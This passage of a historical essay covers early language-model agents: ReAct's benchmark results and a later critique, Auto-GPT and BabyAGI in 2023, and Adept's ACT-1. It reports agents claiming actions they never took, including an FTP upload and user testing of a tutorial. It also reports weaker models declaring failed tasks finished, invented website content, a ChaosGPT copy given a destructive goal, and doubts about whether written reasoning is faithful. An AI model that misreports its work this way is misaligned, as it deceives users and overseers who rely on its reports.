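Yao and colleagues suspected that the repetition came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. If a model has just repeated itself, another repetition may well be the most likely continuation, and without randomness nothing breaks the cycle. They proposed trying better decoding methods, such as beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and compares them. They did not test this, and beam search might not help, because it also favours likely text. Their own remedy was to switch to a different method after a fixed number of steps.

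### Games and shopping

ReAct's larger gains came on tasks where the agent had to act many times. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The agent may have to search more than 50 locations. WebShop is a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy something that fits a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The agent could not spend real money, a limit the researchers chose partly to avoid harmful actions.

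| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Acting alone | 45% | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |
| Expert humans | not tested | 59.6% |

The first three ALFWorld figures are each the best of several attempts. Yao and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt for each type of task, and ReAct averaged 57% across them, with a low of 48%. A user who did not know in advance which examples worked best could expect a result closer to the average. They also tested acting alone with six versions, using the same examples without the thoughts, and its best score was lower than ReAct's worst.

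The comparison with trained agents was less even. The ALFWorld agent in the table had learned by imitating about 100,000 expert runs for each task type. An earlier project had done much better than this agent by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, on 3,553 tasks. The ReAct paper mentions that result in a footnote but leaves it out of the comparison because GPT-2 had been trained on all six task types at once.

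The researchers also tried thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue, that is, thoughts that stated only the current goal and the next part of it. The best version scored 53%, against ReAct's 71%. Agents with these restricted thoughts often misjudged when they had finished part of a task, or did not know where an object was likely to be. This suggests that some of ReAct's gain came from common sense, such as knowing that desk lamps tend to be on desks.

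On WebShop, ReAct closed about a third of the gap between a model that acted without reasoning and expert humans. The experts looked at many more products than ReAct did and reworded their searches more often. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning did not improve results, even with more than 10,000 training instructions. As with WebGPT, the evidence in 2022 gave little reason to expect gains from reinforcement learning.

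### What Yao and colleagues expected

ReAct nevertheless predicted that further progress would come from training. Tasks with many possible actions need more worked examples than a prompt can hold, and fine-tuning removes that limit. In a small test on HotpotQA, the researchers prompted the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to answer questions, kept 3,000 runs that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned smaller PaLM models to reproduce them.

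With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods on the two smaller models, which could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples, but it was the best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on answers or reasoning alone worked much less well, and performance fell soon after training began. Yao and colleagues explained that such training mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while training on ReAct's runs teaches it how to find facts.

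Yao and colleagues concluded that more high-quality human examples would improve ReAct further, and that combining training on many tasks with reinforcement learning "could result in stronger agents". In Google's November 2022 announcement, they described plans for "massive multitask training" and strong reward models. They gave no date or measure of success.

The ReAct paper was more definite about the agent's written thoughts. It said people could read them to see the basis for the agent's decisions and to tell which information the agent had looked up and which it had supplied itself. People could also correct the agent by editing its thoughts.

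### The critique of 2024

In May 2024, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati of Arizona State University argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct's success came from the resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from the model's thoughts. They used newer models than PaLM, kept the ALFWorld game as it was, and changed only the examples.

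In one variation, they gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single plan at the start. In another, called the placebo, they replaced the useful content with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They also took both examples from a different type of task than the one the agent had to solve. The six types share the same rules and up to 80% of their actions, so an agent that really reasoned should still have been able to solve the task.

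A later version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added an agent that acted without thoughts. These are some of its ALFWorld success rates:

| Model | Acting alone | ReAct | Plan at the start | Placebo | Examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
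| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

The critique's best evidence is in the last column, where every model failed more than 90% of the time when given examples from another type of task. Small changes to the examples could also cause large drops. When the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Changing names in the examples, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 27.6% to 1.6%, though GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude lost only a few points. The game kept the old names, so some models may have copied words from the examples that it did not accept.

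In 2022, Yao and colleagues always matched the examples to the type of task and claimed only that the agent could handle new tasks of that type. Their 71% success rate therefore does not show that an agent could do an unfamiliar kind of housework after seeing two examples of another kind. Anyone using ReAct for varied work would have had to write examples for each kind.

But resemblance can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone in the original tests, because both agents saw the same examples. The first two columns are a better challenge to that result. GPT-4 won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them, so the advantage measured on PaLM did not carry over to every later model. For the other three models, the difference was small given the number of games. Claude won 34 of 60 games with thoughts and 26 without, and the 2024 version had reported 44.7% for GPT-3.5 Instruct with ReAct,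 almost the same as acting alone.

The critique's other claims, that neither the position nor the content of thoughts matters much, are less well supported. Writing the plan at the start beat ReAct for the three OpenAI models, but it also beat acting alone for every model except GPT-4, so written reasoning still helped most of them. According to the critique, planning ahead was possible only because the house in ALFWorld does not change by itself. In the Colorado question, by contrast, an agent can't plan to look up the High Plains until its first searches show that they matter.

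GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which had done worse with ReAct than without it, did better with the placebo of empty thoughts than with real ones. The two models that ReAct had seemed to help did worse with empty thoughts, and Claude dropped from 34 wins to 18. So the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for the models they helped.

Bhambri and colleagues repeated their tests on WebShop, but every method scored 8% or less, including acting alone, so those results reveal little about whether thoughts help. They suggested that scores might have fallen because the new requests, drawn at random, resembled the example in the prompt less than the 2022 requests had. Acting alone had scored 30% in the original test, and a difference in the set-up could also explain the drop. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld because it added explanations to its commands, which the game could not read, and the researchers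 held it to the same rules as the other models. They did not rerun the Wikipedia tests, where thoughts serve a different purpose.

### From prompted loops to trained ones

By the time of the critique, developers no longer had to rely on examples in a prompt to get usable commands. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, with models fine-tuned to write requests to outside software in a fixed format. A developer described the available functions, and the model replied with the name of one and the values to give it. Function calling addressed the form of an action, but the model still had to choose the right action and decide what to do next.

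Reinforcement learning addressed that part. In the simplest form, the reward *R* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the adjustment that raises the average reward follows the rule

∇E[*R*] = E[*R* × ∇ log *P*(run)]

where *P*(run) is the probability that the model makes all the choices in that run. Failed runs contribute nothing because their reward is zero, so the rule makes the choices in successful runs more likely. Practical methods usually compare each reward with an average, so that failures count as well.

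The experiment with 3,000 runs was close to one round of reinforcement learning, since it kept the successes and discarded the rest. The main differences were that the runs came from a larger model and that the process stopped after one round. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and keeps making new ones as it improves.

OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) learned in this way to write long chains of reasoning and correct themselves as they went. Researchers also used this kind of training to teach models when to use a tool partway through a problem. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) says that reinforcement learning made agentic models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 possible, and that companies had to go beyond predicting the next token to build reliable agents.

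Shunyu Yao, the first author of the ReAct paper, wrote in *The Second Half*, an essay circulating by mid-April 2025, that "RL finally works", meaning that reinforcement learning now generalised. He said researchers had found a working recipe for solving a wide range of tasks with language and reasoning. A year earlier, he wrote, most of them would have laughed at the idea that one recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, using a mouse and keyboard, and long answers to questions. He expected that choosing and evaluating problems would now matter more than finding new ways to train.

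Yao had reason to favor an approach he had helped propose, but later events support the 2022 forecast. The ReAct paper proposed reinforcement learning and training across many tasks as the way to stronger agents, even though reinforcement learning had added nothing in its own results. Prompting, which had made ReAct so easy to try, turned out to be a starting point. The forecast was less accurate about data, because Yao and colleagues had asked for more examples written by people, whereas accounts from 2025 attribute the progress to trial and reward.

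Models still follow the loop of writing some text, taking an action and reading the result, but they now learn it in training and no longer depend on a few examples in the prompt. This also removes the weakness that Verma and colleagues found, since an agent without examples can't depend on how closely they resemble the task. It may still depend on how closely the task resembles those it trained on. Yao's claim that reinforcement learning had begun to generalise bears on this question, but the critique by Verma and colleagues doesn't settle it because it tested only prompted models.

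### How far people can trust the thoughts

In 2022, the evidence that a person could correct an agent by editing its thoughts came from one game of ALFWorld. The agent had failed after writing something untrue in its seventeenth step. When a person deleted the false sentence and added a hint to a thought six steps later, the agent finished the task. The two edits saved the person from typing dozens of actions. Editing thoughts works because they are part of the context, so an edit changes what the model reads next without changing its weights. Yao and colleagues called this kind of correction an exciting direction for aligning models with people and left a systematic study for later.

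Reading the thoughts also helped diagnose failures. The researchers could sort ReAct's failures by cause only because the runs showed what the agent had been trying to do. One of the ALFWorld runs published by Bhambri and colleagues is just as easy to diagnose. The agent, which had to put a pencil on a shelf, found the pencil and reached the first shelf, then wrote that the shelf was empty and that it therefore needed another one. The second shelf had a mug on it, so the agent wrote that it needed an empty shelf, although it had just rejected one for being empty. After several more thoughts it gave up on shelves and tried a desk.

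It is harder to know whether a thought gives the real reason for an action. Even a correct answer could come with a false explanation. When Yao and colleagues checked a sample of ReAct's correct answers on HotpotQA, they found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% of the correct answers produced by reasoning alone.

An agent's actions could also fail to match its thoughts. In ALFWorld, the game rejected 40% of the actions that GPT-3.5 Instruct took immediately after a thought, and about 80% of those that GPT-3.5 Turbo took. A rejected action doesn't always contradict the thought before it, but the agent was often unable to turn its stated plan into a valid command.

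The 2025 critique also raises doubts about whether written thoughts explain a model's actions. GPT-4 played far better without thoughts, so it did not need written reasoning to choose its actions in those games. When it did write thoughts, they may not have shown everything behind its actions. Bhambri and colleagues also found that the models closely copied the steps in their examples, so a thought may reflect the example more than the model's reason for acting. Claude, however, lost nearly half its wins when the thoughts became empty phrases, which suggests that their content affected its actions. Neither result shows whether a particular thought caused a particular action, because the researchers changed the examples in the prompt and did not test individual thoughts.

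A model trained with reinforcement learning on many attempts may come to depend more on what it writes, which would make its written reasoning more informative. But if the reward depends only on the answer, a run that reaches the right answer with a misleading explanation gets the same reward as one with a faithful explanation.

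## Auto-GPT and the autonomous-agent projects of 2023

ReAct's prompts contained worked examples for one kind of task at a time. In the spring of 2023, two open-source projects needed no task-specific examples and let users type in any goal. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company called Significant Gravitas from Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT on GitHub on 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI within days. Both programs sent prompts to OpenAI's models without changing the models' weights, so they came close to a public test of whether a prompt and a loop were enough to make an agent.

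### How the two programs worked

Auto-GPT first asked the user to name the agent, describe its role and give it up to five goals. The scaffold put these into a prompt with a list of commands, and GPT-4 returned the next step in a fixed format. The commands let the agent search the web, read and write files, run code, generate images, save notes, and start another copy of the model to handle part of the job. After carrying out a command, the scaffold added the result to the input and prompted GPT-4 for the next step.

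Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, printed one step by VueGPT, an agent that was supposed to build a to-do-list website with the programming toolkit Vue. Under "thoughts", the model proposed checking for a newer version of Vue. Under "reasoning", it wrote that the newest version would have the latest bug fixes. It then gave a three-line plan, entered "None" under "criticism", and issued a command to search Google for the update. The program then waited for the user, who could approve the command, approve a chosen number of commands in advance, type in feedback or quit.

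Users could also turn approval off. In an early description of the project, *Auto-GPT*, Richards called this "continuous mode", advised against it, and warned that it might "cause your AI to run forever". He also wrote that the program "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth", but conceded further down that it might not do well in complex business situations and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

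GPT-4's standard version accepted about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and a long run outgrew that. Auto-GPT therefore kept its notes in a vector database. Such a database stores each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so notes on similar subjects get similar lists. To find notes for the current step, the program turns that step into a list *q* of the same length and computes, for each stored note *m*,

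score(*q*, *m*) = *q*₁*m*₁ + *q*₂*m*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*m*ₖ

The highest-scoring notes go into the prompt. Xiao considered the database overkill because a run rarely produced more than a few thousand notes. An ordinary search can score 10,000 notes in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. A more serious limit for an agent that has to track its progress is that the score measures only how closely a note resembles the current step, so a note recording that an earlier step is finished can be left out of the prompt.

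BabyAGI was much smaller, at 105 lines of code according to Nakajima's description, *babyagi*. In an endless loop, the program takes the first task from a list, prompts the model to complete it, and stores the answer. It then prompts the model to create new tasks based on that answer, and prompts it again to reorder the whole list.

*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Nakajima had seen people use ChatGPT as a business partner and wanted to automate the running of an entire company. But his original version did not act on its answers. It could write that it had researched a market, but it had no way to do the research. The *BabyAGI User Guide* for LangChain, a toolkit for linking prompts together, says that BabyAGI can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers soon made versions that could use the web.

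The task list also tended to grow. If each completed task adds three new ones, a list of one task grows to 21 after ten are completed. The program can finish only if each completed task adds fewer than one new task on average. Nakajima's first post on the project, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, lists this overload among the risks. GPT-4 wrote the post from the program's code. In an example from the software company SEP, the list reached 19 items about neural networks, including autonomous weapons, drug discovery and climate modelling. The model put a broad overview of the subject last and noted that it could wait until the other tasks were done.

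### A website in 45 minutes

In April 2023 a reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both programs. In his most successful session with Auto-GPT, he created an agent named WebsiteGPT to design a site for an invented company, Geek-in-Chief Designs. The site was to have a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the company did not collect or sell user data. He also listed stopping as a goal, in case the program kept running.

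WebsiteGPT first proposed searching Google for design ideas and looking at competitors' websites. Its plan included having another copy of the model write the pages. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the reviewer had three working files. The privacy policy stated that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, which contradicted one of his few explicit instructions. The home page described a nonexistent team of experienced developers.

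The agent also proposed uploading the files to a web server, though the reviewer had given it no login details and knew of no command for uploading. Nothing was uploaded, but in its next thought the agent proposed to "focus on our successes with FTP(S) transfer". In another session, the agent decided to test a Windows tutorial on a sample of users, and the reviewer gave permission out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the agent wrote that it had improved the tutorial using the users' feedback, but it had contacted nobody and the text had barely changed.

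These inventions arise because the scaffold puts the model's thoughts into its input alongside the results of real commands, without checking whether the thoughts are true. If the model falsely writes that it uploaded a file, the next step builds on that claim. SayCan's scaffold had a similar fault, but its robot could pick only skills it had, whereas GPT-4 could describe any action in its thoughts.

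The reviewer asked BabyAGI for five Windows how-to articles. The program listed five and wrote the first, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one. It kept doing this, sometimes choosing a topic it had covered two steps earlier, and would have continued until his credit ran out if he had not stopped it. This happened because BabyAGI asks the model to revise the list after every task, and nothing in the code requires the model to keep the original five.

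Auto-GPT also repeated itself. Xiao cited users who had left it running overnight and found it still in the same loop in the morning. He said this happened because the program's few commands could not express many of the tasks people set, and because GPT-4 was poor at breaking a problem into pieces that those commands could handle. ReAct had reported the same fault in 2022, when reasoning errors, including repeated steps, caused nearly half of the method's wrong answers.

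The reviewer blamed much of the trouble on the agents' failure to ask questions. He acknowledged that his instructions for the website were thin, but thought a human designer would have asked for details. He exaggerated when he wrote that the user had no chance to intervene before the end, because Auto-GPT accepted typed feedback each time it asked for approval. But the user first had to notice the problem in a run of dozens of steps.

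### The cost of a step

OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the token, at $0.03 per thousand for the prompt and $0.06 per thousand for the reply. Xiao assumed that each step used the full 8,000 tokens, four-fifths of them prompt:

6,400 × $0.03/1,000 + 1,600 × $0.06/1,000 = $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288

He estimated that a small task took 50 steps on average, which comes to $14.40.

That figure is near the top of the range. The VueGPT step that Xiao printed runs to about a hundred words, so a 1,600-token reply was far from typical, and early steps have short prompts. The cost of a step rises during a run because the scaffold keeps sending earlier steps back to the model. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds 500, half of them written by the model, the first step costs 4.5 cents and the fourteenth 24 cents. By the fifteenth, the prompt reaches GPT-4's input limit. From then on, the scaffold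 must drop or condense older material, so the cost per step levels off and the agent begins to lose the record of what it has done. On these assumptions, a 50-step run costs about $11.

Scattered reports from users fit a range like this. The *Tom's Hardware* reviewer found that a request might cost less than a cent, which suggests short prompts or the cheaper GPT-3.5. Richards put the cost of a full day of development at up to $20. Analytics India Magazine quoted a Hacker News user who had "wasted $10 of API access" (paid calls to OpenAI's models).

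Xiao also complained that Auto-GPT's solutions could not be reused. If Auto-GPT spent $14.40 working out how to find a Christmas recipe, the user would pay the same again for a Thanksgiving recipe because, unlike ordinary software, the program could not save a successful sequence of steps and rerun it with one word changed.

### April 2023

The projects became popular very quickly, although they could do little. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. According to Xiao, Auto-GPT had collected 44,000 stars in seven days by 13 April. VentureBeat counted 82,000 later that month, more than PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, Auto-GPT passed 100,000 on 21 April, when BabyAGI had 12,000. Richards's company announced in October that it had raised $12 million. Kahn thought that free projects like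 these could threaten well-funded start-ups such as Adept, which had made ACT-1 and raised $415 million.

Richards announced Auto-GPT on Twitter with "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" (quoted in DirectIndustry, 2023). Two days later he added the ability to run code and tweeted that Auto-GPT could now "recursively debug, develop and self-improve" (reprinted in Gizmodo). Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* counted image generation and ChatGPT among generative AI's successes so far and declared, "The fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents."

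In an influential tweet that Everyday AI reprinted, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called programs like Auto-GPT the "next frontier of prompt engineering". He wrote that "1 GPT call is just like 1 instruction on a computer", so programmers could string calls together into programs. The comparison leaves out reliability, since errors compound over a chain of model calls, while a processor carries out billions of instructions without a mistake.

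The projects also drew sceptics in the same weeks. CCStartup's *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023) said the two projects did "not very much" at the time, since they needed a lot of human help. The *Tom's Hardware* reviewer could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Xiao thought the public's enthusiasm came from a shallow understanding of how the program worked, though he also thought that agents had a bright future.

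Others worried about what would happen if the programs worked. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control", though he considered running up bills by accident the most immediate risk. Somebody gave a copy named ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and insulted people on Twitter. The investor Nathan Benaich asked how robust the agents would be once many people gave them the "long tail of tasks" that no demonstration had covered.

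The disappointed Hacker News user also predicted that Auto-GPT "will be amazing in a year or so". A year later, OpenAI had not yet released o1, and prompted agents still broke easily. The forecast was probably about a year too early, and the models improved the most.

### Shopping and housework

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He compared several models inside one Auto-GPT-style scaffold, using two of ReAct's test environments. They limited WebShop, the mock shopping site, to its first 50 requests, partly because GPT-4 was expensive to run, and used 134 games from ALFWorld, the household text game. They entered each request as Auto-GPT's goal and presented each possible action as a command. Instructions alone worked poorly, so they added one to three examples of how to use the commands, but no example of a complete run.

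The comparison agents had learned each task by imitation. In another test, the language model received the imitation agent's next move as a suggestion and was asked to use its own judgement.

| Model in the loop | WebShop | WebShop with a suggestion | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
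| Vicuna, an open model | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |
| Imitation agent alone | 22.7% | not applicable | 30.6% | not applicable |

Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT "proves its potential for practical use" and beats trained agents when it runs on GPT-4. On ALFWorld, the GPT-4 version beat the imitation agent by a wide margin despite being allowed fewer steps, 35 against 50. On WebShop, its lead was about one purchase in 50, though it was allowed only 20 steps to the imitation agent's 100. A rule that always bought the first search result scored 6%. But 22 of the GPT-4 version's 34 purchases were wrong, which is hard to describe as practical.

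The weaker models usually reported failed tasks as finished. Claude declared 79% of its ALFWorld games finished but won only 8%. Vicuna scored zero because it could not write its replies in the format the scaffold required.

### Why the agents disappointed

Three explanations for the poor results of 2023 were available at the time or soon after: the models were too weak, nobody had trained them to act, or the scaffold around them was badly made. The *Tom's Hardware* reviewer blamed the models, writing that if the language models got better, "the autonomous agents will get better too". Xiao blamed both the model and the scaffold. The ReAct paper had already argued for more training in 2022.

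Yang and colleagues' results support the reviewer, since changing only the model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised the ALFWorld success rate from 7.5% to 48.5%. GPT-4 also handled bad advice much better. The imitation agent often repeated itself in ALFWorld, and GPT-4 ignored or worked around its useless suggestions. GPT-3.5 followed them into loops and won four games, down from ten without the advice.

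The scaffold also made a difference. When Bhambri and colleagues later ran GPT-4 on ALFWorld in a plain loop, with two complete example runs and no written thoughts, it won 70% of 60 games. Auto-GPT, whose replies included thoughts, a plan and self-criticism, won 48.5% of 134. The two tests used different games, and Auto-GPT had only 35 steps, so the gap doesn't measure the scaffold's exact effect. It does suggest that two worked examples helped GPT-4 more than Auto-GPT's reply format did. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival framework, also criticizes Auto-GPT's flexibility, reporting trouble getting it to follow the instructions for MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, though AutoGen's developers had little reason to try very hard with a competing product.

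Elaborate scaffolding seems to have mattered much less than enthusiasts supposed in April 2023, when they were adding memory stores and teams of sub-agents. By 2025, newer models could repair real software in loops about as short as BabyAGI's, which suggests that poor scaffolds had not been the main obstacle. Unlike BabyAGI, the 2025 coding agents ran every command on a real computer and got back a real result. Agents need at least that much from a scaffold, because one that can only pretend to act will fail however good the model is.

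It is harder to tell whether the 2023 agents were held back by weak models or by models untrained for the task, since the models of 2025 were both more capable in general and trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. Two results from small models help. In the ReAct researchers' test, a model fine-tuned on successful runs beat a prompted one several times its size. On WebShop, the imitation agent, made of two older and far smaller networks trained to shop, nearly matched GPT-4. Its suggestions also improved the scores of all three language models, while random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's score from 12% to 6%. Training on the task evidently gave the small networks something that GPT-4 lacked, despite its much wider knowledge.

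Training by imitation did not eliminate these loops, however. In one ALFWorld game, the trained agent had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. It went to the same cabinet a dozen times in a row, put a salt shaker in the drawer instead, and then kept returning to another cabinet. Its training had not taught it to notice that it was stuck. Someone who saw only this run might have mistaken the agent for Auto-GPT, so repeated steps alone don't show that a model lacks training.

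The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 could handle short chains of actions but had little training in checking their results, and that Auto-GPT's scaffold made this worse by relying on the model's own reports of success. Settling the question would require training GPT-4 itself to check its results while keeping everything else the same, and no experiment in 2023 did this.

### What the work of 2022 had suggested

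Papers published before Auto-GPT existed had described much of what went wrong. BabyAGI's default objective was to solve world hunger, and its first tasks included collaborating with governments and setting up food banks, which it had no means of doing. A language model had made the same mistake when it suggested a vacuum cleaner to a robot that didn't have one. SayCan dealt with this by using affordance scores to estimate whether the robot could carry out each action, but neither Auto-GPT nor BabyAGI had an equivalent. Inner Monologue had shown why a planner needs reports of what its actions achieved, and the ReAct paper had described agents getting stuck in loops.

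The same papers also gave people reasons to think a prompt would be enough, since prompted models had planned for a robot and beaten trained agents at simulated housework and shopping. Those results owed much to examples that closely matched the tasks, which a reader could easily miss, whereas Auto-GPT's users asked for dozens of steps on tasks with no examples.

Vanhoucke's claim that a better language model was enough to improve a robot held up better in 2023 than the projects did, since GPT-4 far outperformed GPT-3.5 in the same scaffold. But he was writing about SayCan, and the enthusiasts of April 2023 extended his idea to agents that lacked SayCan's fixed list of skills and its check on whether an action was feasible.

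## ACT-1 and agents that operate a computer screen

Auto-GPT could act only through the commands its programmers had given it. Most software has no such commands for a language model because it was built for people, who use it through a graphical user interface (GUI) of windows, buttons and menus. In September 2022, half a year before Auto-GPT, the start-up Adept showed a model that used software the way people do. Researchers now call a system that clicks, types and scrolls a computer-use agent. Such agents are appealing because one model could in principle operate every program on a computer without anyone connecting it to each one.

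Adept's founders included David Luan, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar. Luan, the chief executive, had run engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large models. Vaswani and Parmar had co-invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and PaLM. The founders defined general intelligence as a system able to do anything a person can do in front of a computer, and they presented their first model as a step towards it.

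### How ACT-1 worked

ACT-1 was a large transformer that Adept trained to use digital tools. A Chrome extension connected it to the page the user had open, and the user typed a request into a box laid over that page. At each step, the extension gave the model a description of the visible part of the page, which Adept's introductory post, *ACT-1* (2022), calls a custom "rendering". The model then chose an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The extension carried out the action and gave the model an updated rendering.

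This is the same loop as ReAct's, with a different set of actions. ReAct's Wikipedia agent had three commands at every step. ACT-1 could act on whatever the current page contained, so its choice at step *t* was

*a*ₜ ∈ *A*(*o*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ is the rendering and *A*(*o*ₜ) is the set of things on the page that a user could operate. Nobody had to write that list in advance, as Google's researchers had for SayCan's robot, since every website supplied its own. The weakness of the design is that a button missing from the rendering did not exist for the model.

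In Adept's videos, ACT-1 searched a property site for a house in Houston for a family of four with a $600,000 budget. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* describes another in which it looked for a refrigerator under $1,000 on the classified-ads site Craigslist, then wrote to the seller through Gmail. In a third, the user typed one sentence to do a task that Adept said would ordinarily take more than ten clicks in Salesforce, a program for keeping customer records. ACT-1 also put a wrong formula in a spreadsheet column and corrected it after the user typed a hint.

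Many agents of the time read a web page through its underlying code. Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to UI Actions*, pointed out that such code is not always available and that researchers had often paired it with task-specific actions. Their agent received a screenshot and responded with ordinary keyboard and mouse actions. This approach works for any program with a screen, including one that runs outside a browser, but the model has to find the right button in an image instead of picking it by name from a list of elements.

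Adept later built models that could read images. Bavishi, Elsen and colleagues (2023) released *Fuyu-8B*, a small version of the model behind the company's product. They designed it for agents, and it accepted images of any resolution. This is useful for screenshots because shrinking them to a standard size can make small menu text unreadable.

### What the demonstrations left out

Adept gave no success rate for ACT-1. Its post also left out the number of attempts behind each video and any comparison with a person or another system. Adept acknowledged speeding up the videos. Readers in 2022 could tell roughly how often SayCan and ReAct worked, but for ACT-1 they had only a handful of successes that the company had picked.

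Adept promised in the post to publish a technical account with "much more detail", but it seems never to have done so. None of the ten posts it added to its blog by August 2024 was a technical account of ACT-1. They covered new models, a method for faster training, a hardware fault and the company's finances.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a newsletter essay written at the time, notes that Adept had disclosed almost nothing technical and calls the assumption that the model worked perfectly a "very big 'if'". The model was supposed to be most useful for jobs the user could not do alone. But a user who can't organise data in Excel also can't tell whether ACT-1 has organised it correctly. Someone who could check the result could have done the work, and would often have to redo it. The essay concedes that people rely every day on machines they don't understand, such as aircraft, but aircraft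 builders have made them dependable enough to justify that trust.

This argument overstates the difficulty, because checking a task is often easier than doing it. A person who doesn't know how to find the right menu in Salesforce can still see whether a customer's new address is in the record. The argument is much stronger for the spreadsheet, where a wrong formula produces a column of plausible numbers.

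The essay's author also worried about ambiguity. Unlike a line of Python, which has one meaning, a request in English depends on things the speaker leaves out. ACT-1 found a house that met the stated criteria without knowing what the buyer wanted it for, which a human assistant would have asked about or guessed. The author thought the model could only guess or give up, and he saw no good remedy. He thought restricting agents to jobs that need no context would help, but would probably make them too limited to be useful. Adept expected that ACT-1 would in the future ask for clarification instead of guessing or giving up.

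One commenter suspected that a few operations, such as highlighting cells or adding a profit column, account for most of what people do in spreadsheets, so an agent that handled only those could still be valuable.

### What Adept expected

Adept's post makes two claims about speed and correction and ends with four beliefs about the world "a few years from now". All six are loosely worded, so the second column below gives a reading of each that someone in 2022 could reasonably have accepted as a test.

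| What Adept wrote in 2022 | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Most interaction with computers will use natural language, not GUIs | People get more than half of their computer work done by asking for it |
| Beginners will become power users without training | Someone who doesn't know a program gets an expert's results from it |
| Manuals and FAQs will be for models, not people | People no longer look up how to use software |
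| Breakthroughs in all fields will come faster | Action-taking models bring forward discoveries in many fields |
| Delays will be largely imperceptible | Waiting for the agent feels like waiting for ordinary software |
| One piece of human feedback corrects a mistake, and the model gets more useful each time | One correction fixes the error, and the lesson lasts |

The founders were more precise than "a few years" in interviews. Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) quotes Vaswani in May of that year as wanting the models to be extremely general "within three or four years", or between May 2025 and May 2026. By then he also wanted them to use a very large set of tools reliably and, ideally, to have millions of users. In March 2023 Luan expected the assistant he had in mind within two to three years. His example was an engineer who asks for a blueprint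 of a new car part, watches the assistant draw it in the right design program, and then has it test the part in a simulator.

Kelsey Szot, another Adept co-founder, told an Oracle conference in October 2022 that the company was training a model to use "every piece of software on your computer", VentureBeat reported. In the company's announcement of its 2023 funding, Luan promised that users would be able to do "anything they can put into words".

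Adept also had a good plan for reaching its goal. According to Tech Brew, the company planned to teach its models to use common software through reinforcement learning, along with training data from tutorials, message boards and videos. It also planned to release a test version so the models could learn from user feedback. The ReAct paper also recommended reinforcement learning five months later.

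### From a consumer assistant to Amazon

In 2022 Luan distinguished Adept from robotic process automation, an established business in which specialists write scripts for office routines, such as copying invoices from one system to another. The customer's staff first have to document every step, and the script works only for that customer. Adept would instead sell one product for everybody, directly to consumers. Vaswani's example was an assistant that finds a time when a group of friends can all see a film, buys the tickets and emails everyone.

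Investors backed the plan with $65 million in April 2022 and another $350 million in March 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Adept, creator of an AI assistant that automates software tasks, raises $350M* (2023) reported that the money would pay for a first product, the training of larger models and more staff. The new investors included Atlassian and Workday, which sell software to businesses. Vaswani and Parmar left to start Essential AI.

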